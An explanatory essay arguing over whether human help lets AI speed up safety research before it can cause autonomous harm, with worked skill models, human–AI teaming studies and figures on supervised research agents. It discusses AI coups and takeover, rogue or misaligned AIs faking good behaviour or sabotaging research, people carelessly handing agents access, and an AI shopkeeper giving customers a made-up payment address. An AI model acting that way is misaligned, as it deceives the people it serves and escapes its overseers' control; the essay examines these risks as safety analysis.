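# Human help and the gap between useful AI research and dangerous AI

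## Why human help might make AI useful before it is dangerous

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. People in the field disagree about whether AI that can do a large share of research, including safety research, will arrive before AI that can cause a catastrophe. If it does, people will have time to use it to prepare. They won't have that time if the dangerous systems come first or if the useful systems are also the dangerous ones.

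AI may become useful before it is dangerous partly because its skills are very uneven. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025), Helen Toner gives the example of a small shop that the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run for employees. The shop was a fridge with a payment terminal on top. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and took requests by chat, and it did sell things. But when someone offered it $100 for drinks that cost $15, it said it would think about it. It sometimes gave customers a made-up payment address, so their money could not arrive. It also sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. An ordinary shop manager would have caught each of these mistakes quickly, and with that help Claude would probably have been a passable shopkeeper.

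The usual word for this unevenness is *jaggedness*. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures it by comparing models with people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about two standard deviations above the average of expert humans on a mathematics competition, but about one standard deviation below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. These figures only illustrate the method, since two tests are far too few to describe a whole model. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored about half a standard deviation above the human average on the same puzzles, so a particular weakness can disappear within one generation of models.

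Toner still expects some unevenness to persist. Developers can train a model much more easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and code, than on business strategy. Some work also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. She describes a colleague who manages grants at a university and has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to phone for an exception. A person can often fill these gaps easily.

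### The argument and the objection

*Patching* means that a person corrects or does the part of a task that an AI does badly or cannot do. *Supervised research assistance* means that an AI does research tasks while people set the goals, check the results and take over where needed. *Autonomous danger* is serious harm that an AI could cause without any person knowingly helping it.

1. Research and large-scale harm both need many different skills, and a serious lack of one can sink the whole attempt.
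2. For some time, AI systems will be strong in some of these skills and weak in others.
3. Researchers who work with an AI want the work to succeed, so they patch its weak skills.
4. Nobody knowingly patches the weak skills of an AI that acts alone to cause harm.
5. So there will be a period in which AI is very useful for research and cannot yet cause serious harm on its own.

The *complementarity asymmetry* is the claim that people make up for an AI's weak skills in research but not in autonomous harm, so AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous. The five steps are a reconstruction from the work of several writers, none of whom puts them all together and some of whom would reject the conclusion.

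The main objection also has premises.

1. People who want to cause harm can patch an AI's weak skills just as researchers can.
2. People who mean no harm supply missing pieces too, without anyone asking them to. They give an AI passwords, money or control of machines, or they run its code without reading it.
3. A patch works equally well whatever the task is for.
4. So the human help that brings usefulness forward brings danger forward as well, and the safe period may be short or may never come.

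Malicious and careless people weaken different parts of the argument. *Misuse* is harm by people who deliberately use an AI to cause it, so by definition it falls outside autonomous danger. Someone could accept all of the objection's points about criminals and still believe that an AI acting alone will fail for years, but that belief would not be a reason to feel safe. The quantity to watch for misuse is *uplift*, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI than with the other resources available to them. A strong AI may add a lot for someone who already has every other skill, and a weak AI may add something for a beginner.

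Careless help is harder for the argument to deal with, because it falls inside autonomous danger. An employee who gives an AI agent the keys to a server has no idea that he is helping with anything. The argument therefore depends on the word "knowingly". It is plausible that nobody will knowingly help an AI acting alone, but very likely that somebody will help it without realizing.

The argument also depends on how skills combine. In a *weakest-link combination*, the weakest required skill limits success, however strong the others are. A burglar who can open any lock but always sets off the alarm will usually fail. In an *additive combination*, each skill adds value by itself, so a gain in one counts even if another stays weak. E-mail fraud is closer to this, since each convincing message does a little harm whether or not the sender can do anything else. The argument holds only if autonomous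 harm is mostly of the weakest-link kind and the task really requires the weak skill. Strength elsewhere can sometimes replace a skill that looked necessary. Early chess programs that beat grandmasters probably evaluated positions less well than their opponents did, but won by searching through more moves.

### Where the argument comes from

The nearest thing to the full argument is *Cyborgism* (2023), an essay on using language models to speed up alignment research, which is research on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Its subject is GPT models in their raw form, whose only training is to predict how a text will continue. Such a model has wide knowledge and writes fast, but the essay lists four things that it struggles with:

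- **Goal-directedness.** The model continues a document in whatever way the text so far makes likely. Nothing pulls it back towards a purpose when it drifts.
- **Long-term coherence.** It can take in only a limited stretch of text at once. Each mistake also becomes part of the text that it continues, which makes further mistakes more likely.
- **Grounding in reality.** Everything it has to go on about the present situation must be in the prompt. Unless someone types in today's date, it has no good way to get the date right.
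- **Robustness.** Its output varies a great deal from one attempt to the next, and small errors compound until the text no longer resembles anything in its training.

*Cyborgism* proposes leaving these holes in the model and having a person supply the "missing pieces". One tool for this, Loom, has the model write several continuations from any point in a document and lays them out as a tree. The person reads the branches, cuts those that have drifted off topic, and asks for more text on those that look promising. The person provides the purpose and the memory. A day of this work may give the researcher some new ideas, but it doesn't make the model any better at acting alone.

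The essay adds that some of these weaknesses are useful to a person who can choose among a model's answers. A company with a public chatbot has to worry about its worst answers, but a researcher can throw away nineteen bad answers and keep the twentieth, so a model with highly variable output may be better for her. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a related point in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. He thinks the consequences of errors explain much of where AI agents do and don't work well, and he finds research tools more useful than an agent that shops on the web. A bad paragraph in a draft wastes a minute of reading, while a bad purchase wastes money. For an AI trying to break out of a company's computers, errors would be at least as serious as they are for the shopping agent, and it would have no friendly expert to pick the one good plan out of twenty.

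An AI that attacks on its own would also face people trying to make it fail. Toner describes scientific research as a fully cooperative setting, in which nobody is trying to make the AI fail, and contrasts it with military work, where an opponent has good reason to try. Her concern is which industries can adopt AI early, but the contrast applies here too, since defenders would look for the AI's weak skills in order to exploit them. This is probably the best support for the asymmetry, but it covers misuse only in part, because a criminal's AI also faces defenders but has the criminal to help it.

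Paul Christiano expects the same order of events for a different reason. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about how useful AI will become before it is catastrophically dangerous. Research includes generating ideas, noticing problems with them and proposing changes, and Christiano expects AI to make small contributions to all of these well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can double that pace, he thinks it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

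He expects early AI systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then to contribute those abilities to large projects, "initially involving a lot of humans but over time increasingly automated". He also believes that in almost every field of research and development, checking a result is much easier than producing it. If that is right, a researcher can correct an AI's work in less time than she would need to produce it herself.

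Christiano does not conclude that things will go well. The same AI labour also speeds up the building of more powerful systems, and he thinks there is a good chance that a catastrophe would look like a sudden coup by AI. He writes that people may hasten such a coup by letting AI control weapons, but he guesses that it would come less than a year sooner in a world full of AI-controlled weapons than in one where AI only does research. On that estimate, refusing this kind of careless help would delay a coup by some months.

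In a 2025 essay on what he calls "AI for AI safety", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith named this hoped-for period the *sweet spot*. In this zone of AI development, AI systems are capable enough to radically improve humanity's ability to handle AI risk, if people succeed in getting that work out of them, but they are unable to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. The second condition depends on the world as well as the AI, so people can extend the sweet spot to more capable systems by, say, improving computer security. The complementarity asymmetry means that the sweet spot can also start at a lower level of capability, since an AI that could not do research alone may be a great help to someone who can do the rest.

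Carlsmith says it is not clear that anyone will benefit from a sweet spot, "and especially not, for long". There may be none, because any AI that could help that much could also take over. It may be so narrow that companies pass through it before they can use it. Or people may fail to get useful work out of an AI that is capable of it. He also worries about what he calls uneven capability arrival, in which the skills needed for safety work may come much later than those needed to automate research on making AI more capable. In that case jaggedness works against safety, because an AI that codes very well but reasons badly about its own risks would speed up the building of its successors before it could help with safety.

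In his next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith gives a separate reason to expect at least some gap between useful and dangerous AI, one that does not depend on human help. An AI able to escape human control could probably also do alignment research at the level of the best human experts, and a rogue AI would likely have to solve the alignment problem for itself at some point. So someone probably has an AI with that ability for at least some time before a loss of control. However, having such an AI does not guarantee getting honest, high-quality research out of it.

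A commenter on Carlsmith's essay on the sweet spot pointed out that it treats capability as a single quantity, which he thought was an acceptable oversimplification in a toy model. The simplification matters more for the complementarity asymmetry, because a single scale only places an AI above or below a line and can't represent the lack of one skill that a person could provide.

### Whether weaker AI can do enough

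*We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel* (Joe Rogero, 2025) most directly denies that the sweet spot exists. It is part of a sequence, *Against Muddling Through*, which also argues that making an AI good is harder than making it competent. Rogero starts from a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt imagined AIs that do what their developer wants and outperform the top human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other research done on a computer.

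Rogero answers that this much ability, given how fast AI runs and in how many copies, might already be enough to take over the world. He then argues that the work itself would lead the AI to rebel. Instructions always contain conflicts and trade-offs, and an AI that asked a person about every one would get nothing done, so it has to be good at reconciling competing values. It would also spend the equivalent of years thinking about what AIs want and why. An AI like that would notice that its aims differ from its makers' and would ask why it should help them. Even if this did not happen within some range of ability, he expects the leading companies to "blow right past it".

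In a comment on Rogero's post, Greenblatt conceded that AIs of this kind would pose a serious threat. He thought they could probably take over with no further gain in ability if people deployed them widely, assumed they were trustworthy, and let industry expand around them for several years. This would be careless help, because people would provide the access and the factories while believing they were simply running a business.

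But Greenblatt denied that he had ever expected AIs too weak to rebel to do *all* of the safety work. He claimed that people can get a lot of helpful labour, short of full automation, out of AIs that they keep under control, and that this labour then helps them align the somewhat more capable systems that might take over the rest. Rogero still doubts that partial progress on alignment makes a capable AI much safer, and he does not think that AI can make meaningful progress on alignment without being catastrophically competent.

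Part of the disagreement is over what counts as aligning an AI. Rogero asked whether it meant giving the system human values so completely that it would keep them on reflection. Greenblatt said no, he meant an AI that robustly pursues the intended aims while it does safety research and manages the situation, which he thinks requires much less. Weak AI and human researchers could more plausibly achieve this narrower goal together.

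Another commenter, Simon Lermen, suggested that alignment might be like digging in sand, where every shovelful counts, or that there might be bedrock under the sand, in the form of problems that need a genius and that no amount of ordinary labour can solve. In the terms used above, sand is an additive combination and bedrock is a weakest link. Bedrock would be a serious problem for the complementarity asymmetry, because people can only make up for a skill the AI lacks if they have that skill themselves. If neither the researchers nor their AI can make the necessary breakthrough, combining them does not help.

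Carlsmith divides alignment research in a similar place. Much of it is empirical, and people have a good record of judging experiments. Some of it is conceptual and closer to philosophy. People can check that work only by thinking hard about the answer, and their record of judging it is much worse. He hopes that AI can do a huge amount of the empirical work first and that this will help with the rest.

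Greenblatt seems right that weaker systems can contribute, since an AI doesn't need to be capable of overthrowing anyone to write experiment code or look for flaws in a draft. But nobody in the exchange had evidence that would settle whether such contributions would be enough to produce a safe successor.

Patching also works best when the AI lacks skill but is trying to do the work well. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* compares human evaluators to the sweepers in curling, who smooth the ice so that the stone keeps gliding the right way. The comparison holds only if the stone is already heading roughly the right way, and the post acknowledges that the plan fails if the AI is faking its good behaviour. Carlsmith notes that an AI with hidden aims could sabotage its research or hold back its best work. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, told Rogero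 that he still expects to get useful work out of misaligned AIs, including ones that know they are misaligned. But this takes monitoring and restrictions as well as patching, because filling in for an AI's missing skills does not guard against deceit.

### Patching a weakness and training it away

A developer who finds a weak skill in an AI can have a person cover for it or train the model until the weakness is gone. Either approach may get the task done, but the choice matters a lot for safety. If a person covers for the weakness, the AI still has it when acting alone. A skill gained through training stays in the model and all its copies, whoever uses them and for whatever purpose.

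The central warning of *Cyborgism* is that closing the four gaps in GPT, as a company would to improve its product, also brings the model closer to being a powerful agent with goals of its own. If people use AI only as a stand-in for a human researcher, the period when it is useful but not yet dangerous will be very short, because it will do the job poorly until the gaps are closed, and by then the danger will be near. Building a machine that only answers questions does not help much, because a good one has to stick to the question, keep track of a long chain of reasoning, know current facts and avoid mistakes, which requires closing the same four gaps.

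Developers have mostly taken the path that *Cyborgism* warned against. Claude's shop was an attempt to have a model pursue a goal by itself over a long period, a task that a raw text predictor could hardly have started. The 2023 list of weak skills is out of date, but the reasoning behind it applies to whatever the weak skills are now.

It would be difficult to train away only the weaknesses that hold back safety research, because many of the same weaknesses hold back research on more capable AI. AI systems weigh evidence poorly, handle messy conceptual questions badly, and are unreliable where there is no known answer to check against. Progress on any of these is likely to help both kinds of research. Skill at philosophy is perhaps the best candidate for something that would help safety more, but it is hard to see how a model could become good at philosophy without becoming better at unclear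 problems in general. Improvements have spread this way before. For example, asking a model to think step by step began as a small prompting trick but improved answers on many kinds of task.

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt and Julian Stastny accept some of this drawback. They consider how people might eventually hand over safety work to AI entirely, and they want to improve the AI skills that might otherwise fall behind, such as strategic judgement and conceptual work. They would hand over only to systems slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable systems are harder to align and control. Until then, people can "fill in" where the AI is lacking. For instance, if an AI were trustworthy in everything except strategic decisions, people could keep making those decisions until a later system could be trusted with them.

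Greenblatt and Stastny do not expect this to last. An AI about as able as a top human expert might run more than thirty times as fast, so a project that waits for a person at every important decision gives up much of that speed. Meanwhile, rival developers, foreign adversaries and terrorists may be using AI too, and Redwood Research counts all of them among the risks a careful project has to stay ahead of. Developers also have a commercial incentive to make human help unnecessary. Each time a person corrects an AI, the developer can learn where the model is weak and what it should have done, and use that to train the weakness away.

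## A worked model of people filling gaps in AI skills

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much of the complementarity asymmetry depends on the AI and how much on the people around it. Suppose a project needs five skills: execution, knowledge, planning, checking and access. Execution means carrying out each step competently, such as writing code that runs. Checking means noticing when a step has gone wrong. Access means having the accounts, money, machines or permissions that the project requires. The model treats access as a skill because a project can fail without it. Each skill gets a score from 0 to 1, and the project succeeds if every score is at least 0.7.

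Let aᵢ be the AI's score on skill i and hᵢ the person's. In a weakest-link combination, an AI working alone does only as well as its lowest score:

AI alone = min(aᵢ)

With ideal patching, whichever of the two is better at a skill does that part of the work. The pair then does as well as the lowest of these better scores:

AI and person = min over i of max(aᵢ, hᵢ)

The economics paper *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) uses a similar model, in which workers either perform each task themselves or delegate it to the technology.

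Here is one AI and three people who might use it:

| | Execution | Knowledge | Planning | Checking | Access | Lowest score alone | Lowest score with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 (fails) | |
| Researcher | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 (passes) | 0.8 (passes) |
| Skilled attacker | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 (fails) | 0.7 (passes) |
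| Novice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 (fails) | 0.3 (fails) |

A pair fails only if both members are below 0.7 on the same skill. The AI makes up for the skilled attacker's gaps in execution and knowledge, and the attacker covers the AI's gaps in planning, checking and access. Together they just pass, though neither could succeed alone. The novice is below 0.7 on everything, so all three of the AI's gaps remain. The AI gives the novice some uplift, raising the lowest score from 0.1 to 0.3, but the project still fails.

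The same formula applies to the researcher and the attacker. It also applies to an AI acting alone, with every hᵢ set to zero. The asymmetry in this model therefore comes entirely from who works with the AI, not from research and harm being different kinds of activity. Anyone who expects AI to be useful before it is dangerous is predicting who will help it.

Harm could still have a higher pass mark than research if defenders try to make an attack fail, as in Toner's contrast between science and war. At a pass mark of 0.75 for harm, the attacker and the AI would fail, while the researcher and the AI would still succeed at research. But this protection comes from the defenders, and it works against the AI whether or not the attacker helps it.

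### One missing piece

Now suppose that a new version of the AI has better planning (0.75) and checking (0.7), with the other scores unchanged. Its lowest score is still 0.1, because it has almost no access, so a test of whether it can do the project by itself would show no improvement. But it now needs help only with access. If a careless employee provides access at 0.9, the lowest score rises from 0.1 to 0.7, even if the employee scores zero on the other four skills.

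The same employee could have given the older version the same access without causing a disaster, because its checking would have limited it to 0.3. People may therefore learn from experience that a habit is safe and keep it after a new model makes it dangerous.

The novice still fails with the new version, because an access score of 0.5 is too low. If the careless employee's access is also available, the project passes, but the novice contributes only the aim. Misuse then differs from autonomous danger only in whether the aim came from a person or from the AI.

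### Hours saved and speed-up

The researcher in the table passes with or without the AI, so a pass mark does not show what she gains, which is mostly time. Let *s* be the share of her work that she hands over, and let *v* be the cost of checking it, as a fraction of the time that she would have needed to do it herself. If the AI's own running time costs her nothing, then

speed-up = 1/(1 − s + vs)

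Suppose she has a 40-hour project and hands 80% of it to the AI. If checking the AI's work takes no time, she works for 8 hours, a speed-up of 5. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work (*v* = 0.25), she spends another 8 hours on checking, and the speed-up falls to 2.5. At *v* = 1 she gains nothing, and above that the AI slows her down. The value of *v* varies with the work, and some evidence on it comes from researchers supervising AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

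Usefulness is additive in this sense. An AI that can write code but can't plan an experiment still saves the hours she would have spent on code, and if it later learns to make the figures too, those hours add to the total. Speed-ups don't add in the same way. If checking takes no time, handing over the first 16 hours of the project cuts her work from 40 hours to 24, a speed-up of about 1.7. Handing over another 16 hours saves the same amount of time but raises the speed-up from 1.7 to 5. She still has to do the remaining 8 hours herself, so improving the AI's other skills can't raise the speed-up above 5.

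An AI acting alone gets no such partial credit on a weakest-link task, because four-fifths of an attack causes little of the harm that the whole would. But the researcher gets partial credit only because she is there to finish the project, and a criminal can finish an attack too. The AI saves time for someone who could already carry out an attack unaided, just as it does for her, and that person can use the time for more attacks.

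The hours also don't simply add up across research as a whole. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) model a firm's research effort as the product of the outputs of many tasks. High output on some tasks can partly make up for low output on others, but effort falls to zero if any share of the tasks produces nothing. They report that economists disagree about how much such bottlenecks matter. In some models, the hardest steps of research limit growth however much of the rest AI takes over, while others allow explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

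### When small chances of failure multiply

With a pass mark of 0.7, a skill of 0.69 is useless and one of 0.7 is good enough. Real projects more often have some chance of failing at each step. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) gives the standard model of this. It is named after the seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although thousands of the shuttle's other components worked.

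Kremer defines a worker's skill *q* as the expected share of a product's maximum value that survives the worker's task. A *q* of 0.95 could mean a 95% chance of doing the task perfectly and a 5% chance of ruining the product. Mistakes at different tasks are independent. Leaving capital aside, the expected output of *n* tasks is

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

where *B* is the output per worker if everybody does everything perfectly. If each step either works or ruins the project, the product of the *q*'s is simply the chance that the whole project succeeds.

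Suppose an AI attempts a ten-step project, with a 0.95 probability of success at each of eight steps and 0.3 at each of the other two. Its chance of completing the project is 0.95⁸ × 0.3², or about 6%. Making the AI perfect at the eight easy steps would raise this only to 9%. If a person's help instead raised the probability of success at each of the two hard steps to 0.95, the chance of completing the project would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

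Someone who can patch only one of the hard steps raises the project's chance of success to 19%. The first patch adds about 13 percentage points and the second about 41, although each roughly triples the chance of success. One good component adds more when the others are good, a property Kremer uses to explain why firms match highly skilled workers with each other. It also suggests that an AI will raise a skilled attacker's success rate by more percentage points than a novice's, even if both become three times as likely to succeed.

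Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. This assumption is doubtful for AI, because an AI can easily attempt the same step many times. If each attempt has a 0.3 chance of success, ten independent attempts will succeed at least once 97% of the time. Doing this on both hard steps would raise the project's chance of success to about 63% without human help. However, this works only if the AI can tell which attempt succeeded and the failures do no harm, which is less likely in an attack than in research. Because these figures are invented, step-by-step results from a simulated network attack are a better guide to how often AI agents get through such a sequence alone.

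### Many projects and one catastrophe

Steps can multiply within a project, while results add across projects. If 1,000 research groups each have a small chance of a useful result, the expected number of useful results is 1,000 times that chance, and one group's failure does not cancel another's success. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* presents a model of income differences between countries with a similar mixture. A problem anywhere in a production chain can greatly reduce output, but consumers can easily substitute one final product for another, so national income depends disproportionately on the most productive parts of the economy.

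For a catastrophe, one success may be enough. If each of *N* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this is 63%. A low chance of success per attempt is therefore little reassurance if many people or many copies of an AI can try.

The same formula applies to careless help. Suppose each company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving its AI agent access it should not have. If 1,000 companies use agents and make mistakes independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent gets such access, even though almost every company is careful.

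Independence is a strong assumption, though, because copies of one AI share the same weaknesses. If *p* is 0.001 because there is one chance in a thousand that the model can do the task at all, then a thousand copies still have only a 0.1% chance that any of them succeeds. Real attempts will fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and defenders who notice an early failure can make later attempts harder. Human help probably makes the attempts more independent, because different people fill different gaps in the AI's skills and give it different kinds of access. It may therefore raise the danger in this way as well as by raising each attempt's chance of success.

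### How well people patch in practice

Under ideal patching, whoever is better at each part does it, so the pair can never do worse than its better member working alone. Experiments can check this.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested this by pooling 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 on Hedges' g, which measures differences in standard deviations. But it also averaged 0.23 below whichever was better alone, so patching was well short of ideal on the measures in those experiments.

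When people outperformed the AI, the two together beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. One set of experiments had both outcomes. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI on it. If so, the researcher can improve the AI's planning while she is the better planner, but her changes may start to make it worse once the AI plans better than she does.

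However, these experiments test patching rather indirectly. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, so both had usually attempted the whole task. Only three experiments divided the work into parts in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22, but with so few results the true effect could easily be a loss. The method also required a score for each party alone, which excluded tasks that a person or an AI can do only with the other's help, such as the skilled attacker's task in the invented example.

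The losses don't seem to be limited to old AI systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, notes that the studies from 2022–23 taken alone showed no overall gain or loss. But an update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern with generative AI, in an almost entirely different set of 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, since most of the experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for the update, with only small checks by the researchers.

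The update does give some support to patching. Human-AI combinations did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. This is only an association, and those experiments may have differed in other ways, but the model would predict it.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) blame the design of the earlier experiments. Across the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, they found that a typical participant had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions where participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants also saw the AI's explanations, human–AI combinations with this feedback tended to beat the better of the human or the AI alone (by 0.30, though the estimate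 is uncertain), while combinations without it did worse than the better one by 0.31. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so feedback may not have caused the difference.

If feedback is what matters, professional researchers should be better at filling gaps in an AI's skills than these participants, because they work with the same tools for months. Researchers get quick feedback on code, which runs or crashes within minutes, and so does a criminal testing malware. But researchers get much less feedback on the conceptual work that Carlsmith considers hard to judge.

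### When a person and an AI know the same things

The experiments don't explain why a second opinion can make a result worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna et al., 2026) offers one explanation. In its model, a person estimates an unknown quantity from many small, independent clues. The person and the AI each have some of the clues, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has.

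If she allowed for the overlap perfectly, the AI's answer could never make her worse on average. Amin and colleagues then consider someone who treats the AI's answer as independent of her own, and so counts the shared clues twice. Let *P* be the amount of information available before anyone looks at a clue, *H* the information in her clues and *A* the information in the AI's (all measured as precision, the inverse of variance). Her expected squared error with the AI is

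1/T + 2λA/T², where T = P + H + A

Working alone, she has an error of 1/(P + H) and the AI has an error of 1/(P + A). The second term of the formula is the penalty for overlap.

Comparing these errors gives two thresholds. If more than half of the AI's clues are ones she already has, a weak AI makes her worse, and it begins to help only when *A* exceeds (P + H)(2λ − 1). Above a higher threshold the AI is so good that she spoils its answer by mixing in her own. The combination beats both parties only between the two. With *P* and *H* both set to 1, their formulas give these ranges:

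| Overlap λ | The AI helps her once A is above | The AI does better without her once A is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 2.56 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 1.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 0.75 | no range in which the pair is best | |

The range in which she and the AI do best together narrows as their knowledge overlaps more, and it disappears at an overlap of 0.75. Researchers may well be near the high-overlap end of this table. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgements may be correlated because both rely on the same literature. A scientist may take an AI's agreement as confirmation when both have learned the same mistake from the same papers.

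The model concerns two opinions about one quantity, so it applies well to planning and checking, where the person and the AI each form a judgement and someone has to weigh the two. It hardly applies to access, because a password works just as well when the person who provides it misunderstands the rest of the project. In real patching, the losses therefore probably affect the researcher's help more than the careless employee's, since the researcher mainly contributes judgement and the employee contributes only access. This counts against the complementarity asymmetry, because people may be most efficient at supplying the kind of help that brings autonomous danger closer.

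### Why people stop patching

The model also assumes that the person's scores stay the same when the AI becomes available, but they may rise. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model a worker with a fixed amount of time who can concentrate on fewer tasks once machines take over the rest. An attacker or researcher who no longer has to write code has more time to plan.

People may also become less careful. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models a team in which each worker can see whether the previous one made an effort, and slacks off if that person slacked off. Everyone keeps working because they fear setting off this chain. An AI that always makes an effort breaks the chain, so a manager who brings one in has to pay the remaining people more to keep them trying.

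A firm may not ask a person to fill a gap in an AI's skills, even if that person would do it well. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why a firm that wants to save time might give an AI steps that its workers do better. In the paper's model, a worker checks each piece of AI output and has the AI try again until it succeeds. The AI can also do several steps in a row, with the worker checking only the last. The worker's expected time on such a chain is the time needed for one final check divided by the chance that every step succeeds.

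Their example has three steps:

| Step | Time to do by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.9 |

If the firm assigns each step separately, it should give the first two to the worker and the third to the AI, at a total cost of 35.4. The worker is much better at the second step, where the AI would need about 11.7 units of checking to replace 6 units of work. But if the AI does all three steps in a row, the cost is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. The chain fails almost three times out of four, but trying again is still cheaper than interrupting it for a person. So the firm gives the AI all three steps, including the second, where the AI is weakest.

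Demirer and colleagues find some signs of this in practice. They combined lists of the tasks in different occupations with data on what people use Anthropic's Claude for, and found that the steps done by AI tend to be next to each other. AI was also more likely to do the same kind of step in workflows where it did the neighbouring steps. These are correlations, and the researchers used a language model to order many of the task lists. However, they found similar patterns in processes that practitioners had ordered themselves.

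The calculation assumes that the final check catches every failure. This may be roughly true for a program with good tests, but is much less likely for a research report with an error in an analysis that nobody looked at. If the check misses such errors, the firm saves the same time but ends up with worse work. An attacker would have a different reason to keep a person at the weak step, because each failed attempt risks discovery.

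The change from patching to chaining can also be sudden. In a two-step version of the example, the AI gradually improves, but the worker keeps doing the hard step until it becomes cheaper for the firm to chain both steps and check only the end. At that point the AI succeeds at the hard step only about 40% of the time. A laboratory that followed the same reasoning could stop supervising a step after a small improvement in its AI, even though the AI still failed at that step more than half the time.

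## Researchers supervising AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies now use their own models to do much of the work of building the next ones, so their research departments are the fullest real-world example of supervised research assistance. The researchers are experts who use the tools all day and can step in when an agent goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on this work in September 2026, and an outside group examined Anthropic's data that autumn.

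### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September. The term refers to a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still choose what to study and which findings to follow up, and make decisions about scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

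By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The ratio measures how much researchers delegate but not how much they gain, since an hour of agent work may be worth much less than an hour of human work.

OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' output by type of research work. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring running experiments, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Counting words probably understates planning, because a decision about what to study next can fit in one sentence. Still, the small fraction matches the company's account of what people do. The agents have also replaced some help that colleagues used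 to give each other. Attendance fell during 2026 at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

To measure how often the agents succeed, OpenAI used an AI classifier to pick out researchers' tasks with a clear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

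### What the interventions are worth

If every one of those interventions was necessary, fewer than half of these successes would have happened without a person, so patching more than doubled the success rate. If none was necessary, patching had no effect on the rate. The real effect is probably in between, because a researcher may step in either to rescue a failing run or because she has changed her mind about what she wants.

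An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), read one of OpenAI's charts as showing an 80% time horizon of roughly 15 minutes on real research tasks without human help. On that reading, a researcher who wanted an agent working alone to succeed four times out of five would have to split her project into tasks that would take a skilled person about 15 minutes each. With occasional human help, agents finished tasks 16 to 32 times as long.

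Together, the two figures roughly measure how much patching helps, but their ratio exaggerates the effect. Naam's figure requires success four times out of five, while OpenAI's intervention figure covers only tasks that succeeded, some of which needed no human help. Intervening early can also hide what an agent would have done alone, since the agent might have noticed its own mistake an hour later. Measuring the effect properly would mean giving the same tasks to agents with and without help.

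The intervention figure also leaves out help given before the work starts. Someone has to define a "well-defined" task. A researcher who spends a morning turning a vague question into a clear assignment has made up for a weakness in the agent's planning, but this doesn't count as an intervention.

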